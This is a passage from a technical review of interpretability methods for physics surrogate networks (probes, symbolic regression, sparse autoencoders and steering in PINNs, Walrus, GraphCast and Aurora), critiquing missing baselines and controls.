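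A better test leaves the coefficient's value out of the training objective. Tan and colleagues trained a PINN on ten exact values of a heat equation's solution and made the diffusion constant a trainable parameter that started at zero. Training brought it to 0.196, close to the true value of 0.2. The network learned the coefficient from the data, but the researchers still supplied the term u_xx.

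They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the PINN's output. It returned

u = sin(3.144x) e^(−1.981t)

which is very close to the exact solution, sin(πx) e^(−1.974t). This is a formula for one solution, not for the equation. Tan and colleagues obtain a diffusion constant of 0.201 by dividing 1.981 by π², a step that assumes the heat equation. A reader who assumed u_t = −ku would conclude from the same formula that k is 1.981.

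### Formulas for parts of a network

In 2020, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues fitted formulas to the values inside graph neural networks that they had trained to predict the motion of interacting particles. For each pair of particles, a small network computes a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds together the messages to each particle, and a second small network turns the sum into the particle's acceleration.

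Forces add in the same way, which constrains the messages. Suppose the second network returns the correct force for a single message and the correct total for a sum of messages. Its output for a sum must then equal the sum of its outputs for the individual messages, so it is a linear function of the messages. If a message has as many components as the force and this function is invertible, each message component is a linear combination of the force components. Cranmer and colleagues found such combinations in their trained networks, and symbolic regression on the messages recovered the force laws.

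The argument depends on the size of the messages. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment in two dimensions with four kinds of force and five designs. For each design, they searched for formulas for eight message components, two per force. The table gives the number of formulas they counted as having the correct form, including some with a missing direction or a small extra constant.

| Design of the messages | Correct formulas, out of 8 |
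|---|---|
| 100 components | 4 |
| 100 components, with a penalty on their size | 6 |
| 100 random components, pushed toward a standard normal distribution | 4 |
| 2 components | 8 |
| Components removed during training until 2 remain | 8 |

The networks with 100 unrestricted components predicted accelerations about as accurately as those with two (for example, average errors of 24.1 versus 25.3 for the 1/r² force). Accurate prediction was therefore not enough to make the force readable. With 100 components, a network can spread the force over many of them, and no single component has to follow a simple law.

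Even the successful formulas could describe something other than the intended quantity. The formulas for the 1/r and 1/r² forces omitted the mass of the particle receiving the message. Tan and colleagues explain that the first network can compute accelerations instead of forces, in which case the second only passes on the total. Both arrangements give the same predictions.

Splitting the network into parts also made the search feasible. If each of the two small networks has N candidate formulas, a program that searches the raw data has to consider N² combinations. Fitting each network separately means considering only 2N formulas. In the experiments, symbolic regression on the raw data did not find the forces.

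A researcher can test a formula for part of a network by putting it in place of that part. Tan and colleagues did this with a network trained on the Lorenz system, a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. The network received ten mixtures of the three variables and compressed them to three numbers, and a smaller network inside it predicted how these would change. Replacing the smaller network with formulas raised the mean squared error from 8.2 to 15.7 on later data from the training trajectory. Both errors are tiny compared with the data's variance of about 8,600.

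On 200 new trajectories, the formulas had a much lower error than the network they came from. This made them more useful for prediction, but they no longer described what the network did on those trajectories. They were also not exactly the Lorenz equations in other coordinates, because two of the three formulas contain cubic terms, and the Lorenz equations stay quadratic under a linear change of variables.

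### Formulas for a probe's output

Internò and colleagues then fit formulas to the output of their linear probes, in a method they call PhyIP. They used symbolic regression, which looks for a formula that gives the probe's output in terms of physical variables such as pressure and density.

For the simulated layer of turbulent gas, the search returned E ≈ 1.48 P, where E is internal energy and P is pressure. The true relation is E = 1.5 P, so the coefficient is off by 1.3%. The probe itself was much less accurate, with an average error of 37%. The raw-input baseline had an average error of 58%, though its form put it at a disadvantage.

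The formula is weak evidence that the surrogate learned the relation, because the energies used to fit the probe were calculated from the pressure. Any probe that reproduces those energies well should lead to a formula near 1.5 P, whichever network it is applied to. Fitting the formula directly to the energies would give 1.5 P without a network. Internò and colleagues also show that the formula works at cooling rates new to the surrogate, but E = 1.5 P holds for this gas at every cooling rate.

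For the red supergiant star, the search returned

E ≈ 1.45 P + 0.42 ρ v_r²

where ρ is density and v_r is the speed of the gas toward or away from the star's centre. Internò and colleagues interpret the second term as a correction for the kinetic energy of convection, and point out that it has the right units. But internal energy does not include the kinetic energy of the flow. The term may instead reflect a correlation between speed and energy in this particular star, or an error in the probe. The units are not strong support, because the search heavily penalised formulas with inconsistent units.

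The third case was a supernova. The surrogates predicted this flow poorly, and no probe's output had a correlation above about 0.2 with the true energy. The search nevertheless returned a formula:

E ≈ 0.35 − 0.06 / (P + 0.2)

The energy in the formula rises with pressure but levels off at 0.35. The leveling off is unphysical, but it isn't the "unphysical inverse scaling" that Internò and colleagues describe. They are still right to treat the result as a failure. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when there is no law to find.

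The same caution applies to derivatives. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to u_xx and then searches for a formula in u, u_x and u_xx that matches the probe's output. If the probe is accurate, the search will return u_xx, because that is what the probe was fitted to. This formula describes the probe on the data used in the search. It is evidence about the network only if it also holds on fields where competing formulas fail, such as a straight temperature ramp, and the same procedure on an untrained network does not produce it.

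### The dispute over fine-tuning

Internò and colleagues developed PhyIP partly in response to a study by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, *What has a foundation model found?* (2025). Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict accurately. To find out whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, they fine-tuned it (continued training its weights) to return the force on a planet. Symbolic regression on its answers produced complicated formulas instead of Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to m_1 m_2 / r². According to Tan and colleagues, the implied law differed from one sample to another. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer predicted orbits without having learned the force behind them.

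Internò and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning destroyed what the transformer had learned. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of 109 million parameters and compared several ways of obtaining the force. The table gives averages over 50 test sets that differ from the training data.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, transformer unchanged | 24.5% | 0.91 |
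| Small neural network as probe, transformer unchanged | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Linear regression on the raw inputs | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 81.5% | 0.05 |

A measure of similarity between the transformer's activity before and after fine-tuning stayed near 1 in the early layers but fell below 0.2 in the later ones. Among the most altered units, the best correlations with speed and radius fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not change. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so the transformer could do well on those data without a law that works for other stars.

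This is good evidence that fine-tuning on narrow data can be misleading, but weaker evidence that the original transformer had learned Newton's law. Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its performance on the same 50 test sets, which makes the score of 0.91 somewhat too favourable. They also did not include an untrained transformer in their comparison. The force is a nonlinear function of position, so a linear regression on the raw inputs was likely to do poorly, and an untrained transformer's random nonlinear features might have done better.

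The formulas are less conclusive than the main text suggests. Internò and colleagues highlight a formula for the linear probe's output that contains 1/r², but their appendix lists three:

- 0.1/r² plus a sine term
- 1/(1/r + 1.16)
- three sines nested inside one another

Only the first contains Newton's 1/r² dependence on distance, and that term includes neither mass. In the second, the force grows with distance. The second also closely resembles 1/(1/r + m_2), which they label "distorted decay" in the formula they attribute to the fine-tuned transformer. Here m_2 is the star's mass, which equals 1 throughout the fine-tuning data.

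Results for the real solar system were mixed as well. The linear probe's output had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true force on Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70%. The fine-tuned transformer did worse overall. Its output for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun pushed the planet away.

The two groups may both be partly right, because they tested different claims. The linear probe tests whether the force can be decoded from the transformer. Fine-tuning tests whether the transformer uses the force when it learns a related task, and a network can encode a quantity without using it. Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers learn Newtonian forces only under certain constraints, such as a limit on how much of the past orbit they receive.

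An intervention would address the disagreement more directly than another formula. A researcher could change the encoded force in the original transformer, without fine-tuning, and check whether the next predicted positions shift by the amount Newton's laws require.

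## What probing has found in surrogates trained on simulation data

Researchers have changed hidden features in several large surrogates for fluids and weather and watched how the predictions responded. Most have looked for rotation, in the form of vortices, storms or vorticity, and they have rarely looked for derivatives such as u_xx. Vorticity is calculated from derivatives and measures how fast the fluid is turning at each point.

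### Vorticity and its baselines

For a flow in two dimensions, let U be the velocity in the x direction and V the velocity in the y direction. The vorticity is the difference of two first derivatives:

ω = V_x − U_y

If the fluid turns like a solid disc at rate Ω, then U = −Ωy and V = Ωx, so the vorticity ω is 2Ω everywhere. A flow can also have vorticity without a vortex. In a shear flow, where neighbouring layers slide past each other in straight lines, V is zero and ω = −U_y, which is large wherever the speed changes quickly between layers. The sum U_x + V_y is the divergence, which is zero everywhere in an incompressible flow. Enstrophy is ω² added up over the domain.

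On a grid, central differences give

ω ≈ [V(x + h, y) − V(x − h, y) − U(x, y + h) + U(x, y − h)] / (2h)

This estimate is a weighted sum of four neighbouring velocities, so one convolution can compute it from the raw input. A linear probe on the raw values around each point recovers it with an R² of 1, as it does for the finite-difference slope and curvature, and no hidden layer can beat that score. Researchers still need this baseline, because a hidden layer that only copied the neighbouring velocities would also score 1.

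The baseline is much weaker if it leaves out the neighbours. For example, a regular array of vortices with U = sin x cos y and V = −cos x sin y has vorticity 2 sin x sin y. Over a full period, this is uncorrelated with U and V at the same point, so a linear probe on those two values has an R² of 0. Any layer that holds the neighbouring velocities will score higher.

An untrained network can also make vorticity easy to decode. A 3 × 3 convolution over U and V takes in 18 values. If it has 18 random filters and no nonlinearity, the filters' outputs almost always determine all 18 values, so a linear probe can combine those outputs into any 3 × 3 stencil over U and V, including the one for vorticity.

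Many studies use a nonlinear target, such as enstrophy or the points where |ω| is largest. For these targets, a fair raw-input baseline computes ω from the velocities and applies the same nonlinear step.

### Steering Walrus

Two studies examined Walrus on the same kind of simulation, a two-dimensional shear flow whose layers may roll up into vortices, but reached quite different conclusions.

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, recorded the activity in the last of Walrus's 40 blocks, just before the decoder that produces the output fields. They averaged it separately over simulations with vortices and over laminar ones, in which the fluid moved in smooth parallel layers. The difference between the two averages is their vortex direction. They steered Walrus by adding a multiple of this direction to the block's activity at every predicted step.

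Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices smoothed the flow into parallel layers, and adding the direction to a laminar flow produced vortices. The second result is stronger evidence, because Walrus predicts changes to the fields and the subtraction might only have set those changes to zero, leaving the initial layers in place.

After Fear and colleagues averaged the direction over space, it also affected other systems. It strengthened convection in a fluid heated from below and added rotating structures along the shocks in a compressible gas. In a simulated chemical reaction with no fluid motion, it turned drifting spots into spirals.

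These experiments show an effect on the output, but not that Walrus has a feature for vorticity, because vortices and vorticity are different. In an unforced two-dimensional flow with periodic boundaries, viscosity can only reduce enstrophy, so the roll-up of shear layers into vortices adds no enstrophy and only rearranges the existing vorticity. The two groups also covered the same four viscosities, so they must have differed in their initial conditions or in the times sampled. The vortex direction may include those differences too.

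Some of the effects were unphysical. When Fear and colleagues kept the direction's spatial pattern, subtracting the direction from a laminar flow inverted the pressure field. They point out that suppressing vortices should have flattened the pressure. The inverted field can't be a vortex turning the other way, because a vortex has low pressure at its centre whichever way it turns. A simpler explanation is that steering so close to the decoder adds or subtracts a fixed image in each output field. The spatially averaged direction did not invert the pressure, but it produced smaller, less well-formed vortices even at a higher strength.

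A second direction comes closer to a derivative term. Fear and colleagues compared shear flows with equal viscosity but a 50-fold difference in how fast a dye-like tracer diffuses. This diffusion constant multiplies the tracer's second derivatives in the equations. Adding the resulting direction blurred the tracer's edges and subtracting it sharpened them, as expected, but the direction also changed the velocity and pressure. The tracer doesn't affect the flow in these simulations, so a feature specific to tracer diffusion should have left both unchanged. The direction seems to control smoothing more generally.

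Fear and colleagues judged the results by eye. They did not report the vorticity of the steered flows or the effect of steering along a random direction of the same size. That comparison would be particularly useful for the chemical reaction, which can form spirals without steering at other parameter values. Another simple check is the divergence of the steered velocities, which should stay at zero in the shear flow.

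Studies of video models have used more quantitative tests. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) measures how often steering reverses the direction of a rolling ball, and includes comparison directions. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that steering an object's direction of motion with one to five probe directions left an average error above 50°. Using about 20 directions reduced the error to 12°, as measured by a separate probe not used for steering. A single direction may therefore not be enough to control even a simple physical quantity.

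### The sceptical study of Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on block 20, in the middle of Walrus. For each feature, they added up its activity over the block's 32 × 32 positions and computed the Spearman rank correlation between that total and the simulation's enstrophy over time. The best feature reached a correlation of 0.85 on their reference simulation.

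Rosenfeld and Sonnewald then shuffled the enstrophy values in time to see what scores would arise by chance. The 99th percentile of the shuffled scores was 0.30, and about 10% of all features exceeded it, though a figure caption gives 6%. They concluded that correlation with one physical quantity was not enough to find the features that matter.

Since viscosity can only reduce enstrophy in this flow, ranking the time steps by enstrophy should put them in reverse order. A feature's Spearman correlation with enstrophy would then be exactly the negative of its correlation with time, and any feature that decreased steadily during the simulation would have a perfect score, whatever it represented. A second ranking, which appears to use the rate of change of enstrophy, gave a best score of 0.50, barely above its threshold of 0.48.

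This may also explain part of their main negative finding. When they mapped the top features, some picked out similar regions in two simulations at time step 15, but the resemblance disappeared later. Ranking features by their correlation with a falling quantity selects those that are most active early on, so we would expect their maps to become less coherent over time. Correlating each feature's map with the map of ω² at a fixed time would avoid this problem.

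The two studies differ in almost every part of their method:

| | Fear and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Sonnewald |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Walrus | Last of 40 blocks | Block 20 |
| Source of the feature | Difference between two labelled groups | Sparse autoencoder without labels |
| Physical target | Presence of vortices | Total enstrophy at each time |
| Test | Change the activity and run the flow forward | Correlate the feature and inspect its map |
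| Prediction length | Many steps | One step |
| Untrained network | Not reported | Not reported |
| Raw-input baseline | Not reported | Not reported |

The two studies' results are compatible. The difference between two labelled groups always gives a direction, and changing the network along that direction near the decoder is likely to affect the output. A sparse autoencoder might split the same direction among many features, none of which tracks enstrophy. Judged by the four claims, the steering study shows an effect on the output without identifying a derivative, and the sceptical study shows only a correlation, which time may explain. Steering Walrus with the best-ranked features from block 20 and measuring the vorticity of the output could connect the two findings.

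### Fluid surrogates and neural operators

In *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, Hu and Liu (2025) studied flow past a cylinder and used vorticity itself as the target. They examined MeshGraphNets, a surrogate that represents the fluid as a network of connected points, or nodes. Every node receives information from its neighbours at each of nine steps. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the nodes' final activations.

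They selected the most prominent features, added up their activity at each node, and picked out the nodes with the highest totals. They compared these with the 10% of nodes that had the highest vorticity. Precision is the share of selected nodes that were in this 10%, recall is the share of the 10% that the method selected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Hu and Liu ranked features by three different criteria:

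| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, features ranked by variance | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder, ranked by average activity | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder, ranked by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Overall size of the node's activity | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Random nodes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Hu and Liu write that all three autoencoder versions beat the other methods, but the entropy version only ties with one of them, the overall size of the activity. The ratio of recall to precision implies that each method selected about three quarters as many nodes as there were in the top 10%, so even a perfect ranking would have had an F1 of only about 0.86. Vorticity computed from the raw velocities would reach that score by construction, but Hu and Liu did not include this baseline or an untrained surrogate.

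The shape of the channel may account for much of the 0.60. Fluid sticks to solid surfaces, so velocity changes steeply beside them and vorticity there is high. Hu and Liu first selected nodes on the surface of the cylinder, then those at the inlet, outlet and walls, and finally those in the wake. A feature that marked solid surfaces could therefore score well without measuring rotation. Repeating the comparison on wake nodes alone would be more informative.

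The score also combines many features, so it doesn't show that any single feature follows vorticity. In terms of the four claims, it shows that total activity correlates with the places where vorticity is high, and this correlation is only slightly stronger than the one for the simplest measure of total activity.

*Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar, 2025) describes a sparse autoencoder for neural operators in which each feature is a map over the domain instead of a single number. When a handwritten digit moved across an image, the same features stayed active and their maps moved with it, while an ordinary autoencoder switched to other features. This could help track vortices. But Tolooshams and colleagues have so far trained it on synthetic data and photographs, and they leave the hidden layers of physics surrogates for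 later work, so their results are not evidence for any of the four claims about derivatives.

### Learning to encode enstrophy without learning physics

*Readable Is Not Steerable* includes the controls that the Walrus and cylinder studies lack. Its networks take in velocity on a 64 × 64 grid, and the test simulations are separate from the training simulations. Training made enstrophy easier to decode. A linear probe recovers the logarithm of enstrophy with an R² of 0.73 from an untrained network and 0.93 from a network trained to predict its own hidden features at a later time.

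Learning fluid physics did not explain the difference. A second network was trained on the same initial flows, but they evolved under artificial rules that made each wave fade and shift independently. Enstrophy was significantly easier to decode from this network than from the one trained on real fluid dynamics. A third network was trained without any data on how flows change over time. It learned only to give similar features to shifted, rotated or reflected copies of the same flow, and it also scored higher for enstrophy than the network trained on fluid dynamics.

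This is a much harder test than comparing a trained network with an untrained one. Its result suggests that a surrogate may encode enstrophy because enstrophy usefully summarizes a snapshot of a flow, regardless of how the flow then evolves.

The same study also measures how well steering changes specific quantities. One is the logarithm of enstrophy divided by energy, which is high when the flow consists of small eddies. In an exploratory experiment, this quantity could be read almost perfectly from one direction in a network's activity, but pushing the activity along that direction did not change the output. A later design routed information so that a controllable direction would be more likely to form. To count as a success, a direction had to change the small-eddy measure much more than the overall energy and keep the flow's spectrum realistic. Three of five newly trained networks met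 all the criteria, but the study had set a threshold of four in advance.

### Cyclones in GraphCast

GraphCast is Google DeepMind's weather model, which takes in the state of the atmosphere at two times six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 processing layers. They compared each feature with hand-labelled maps of tropical cyclones. The best feature had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit in the layer.

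The single unit performs better than chance, although MacMillan and Ouellette describe it as essentially random. Cyclones cover only about one node in 10,000, so flagging every node would give an F1 of 0.0002. The unit's F1 of 0.01 requires a precision of at least 0.5%, roughly 50 times the share of nodes inside cyclones. The comparison also favours the autoencoder, because its features are zero at most nodes and so produce few false alarms. The fitting procedure gave cyclone nodes as much total weight as all the others, which tends to make an ordinary unit flag too many nodes.

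Cyclones have strong vorticity, which is computed from derivatives of the wind. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that the feature merely detects vorticity above some threshold. Such a detector would have to ignore the sign of the vorticity, because the feature is active in both hemispheres and cyclones turn in opposite directions in each. Scoring thresholded absolute vorticity against the same labels would test this, but they do not report such a baseline. They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, but MacMillan and Ouellette compared them with the trained model's features only by eye.

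Their intervention on the cyclone feature is stronger evidence. In a forecast of Hurricane Ida, they increased or decreased the feature by 5%, 10% or 50% at every step for ten days. Increasing it strengthened the winds and lowered the central pressure, and decreasing it weakened the storm. Every change except the 50% increase produced a plausible storm that followed roughly the same path and faded over land.

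Unlike Fear and colleagues, they checked the results against physical laws. One check uses divergence: air that spreads out horizontally must be replaced by air moving vertically. Another compares the wind around the storm with the wind needed to balance its pressure gradient:

g Z_r = v²/r + f v

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, Z_r is its slope away from the storm's centre, v is the speed of the wind around the centre at distance r, g is gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The balance held well for moderate changes to the feature.

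This shows that the feature affects the strength of storms in the output. It doesn't rule out the vorticity explanation, because strengthening a vorticity detector that later layers use could also strengthen a storm. MacMillan and Ouellette also note that later layers may repair an unrealistic change, in which case the balance would be weak evidence about the feature. Changing an unrelated feature by a similar amount would help separate these possibilities.

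Which feature best matches cyclones also depends on the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on each of GraphCast's 16 layers, changing only the random seed. In layer 8, the best feature's typical F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308, so some autoencoders had one clear cyclone feature and others had two nearly equal ones. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on any of these features, so their results are only correlations.

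They also found that the best features in the later layers matched a cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position. A researcher who probes a late layer for vorticity should therefore compute the target from both the current field and the next one. Otherwise, a feature that follows the predicted vorticity could seem to encode the current vorticity poorly.

*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) introduces another way to follow a forecast through a model's layers, by translating hidden states into physical variables. If these include winds, a researcher could calculate vorticity at each layer. The method works only if directions in the hidden state keep the same meaning from layer to layer, and abrupt changes occur where a model changes its resolution.

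### Microsoft's Aurora

Aurora, Microsoft's weather model, has an encoder that compresses the atmosphere into hidden features before the main network processes them. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025) trained linear classifiers on these features using two and a half days of weather. The classifiers told land from sea with 99.89% accuracy. A later abstract, *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2026), held out a quarter of the world's longitudes and still reported 99.87%. But Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input, so the classifiers may only have recovered that map.

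The same is true of extreme heat, which Richards and Balan defined by thresholds on another input, the temperature near the ground. For the most extreme threshold, accuracy was 98.99%. But the published precision and recall imply that only about 3.4% of cases were extreme, so always answering "no" would have been about 96.6% accurate.

Their third target is the closest to a derivative. The K-index, which forecasters use to estimate the chance of thunderstorms, is

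K = (T_850 − T_500) + D_850 − (T_700 − D_700)

where T is temperature, D is dew point and the subscripts are pressure levels, from 850 near the ground to 500 higher up. The first bracket is a finite difference of temperature with height, without the division by distance. Classifiers recognised values above 20 with 98.83% accuracy and values above 35 with 99.27%. The index is a weighted sum of five numbers, so a linear classifier given those numbers would make no errors. Aurora receives humidity instead of dew point, which makes the relation slightly nonlinear, but a raw-input baseline would probably still do very well. Richards and Balan report neither that baseline nor an untrained encoder. Their results establish that the information is decodable, but not that Aurora worked anything out.

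*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) examined the most compressed layer of a small version of Aurora. The main pattern of variation there separated winter from summer. Stormy and calm days overlapped, but the study included only 17 stormy days and 30 calm ones, so it could easily have missed a difference. Kasteleyn and Lucic defined storms by wind speed alone and suggest using vorticity in future work, since it would distinguish a rotating storm from a burst of wind.

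They also traced which input points contributed most to Aurora's hidden features for Europe during the Great Storm of 1987. Masking the top 1% of points changed the pressure forecast 3.31 times as much as masking random points. This shows that Aurora depends on the region around the storm, but masking inputs doesn't identify a hidden feature. The random points were also an easy comparison, because a network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring points more easily than a gap that covers a storm. Masking connected regions of the same size elsewhere would be fairer.

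A test for vorticity in Aurora would need to avoid the encoder's first step. Kasteleyn and Lucic explain that Aurora divides each input map into square patches and applies a linear projection to each one. The air-pollution version described in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) uses patches of 3 × 3 grid points, which include all four neighbours in the vorticity formula. Even a random projection would preserve the vorticity at the patch's centre if it produced at least as many numbers as it took in.
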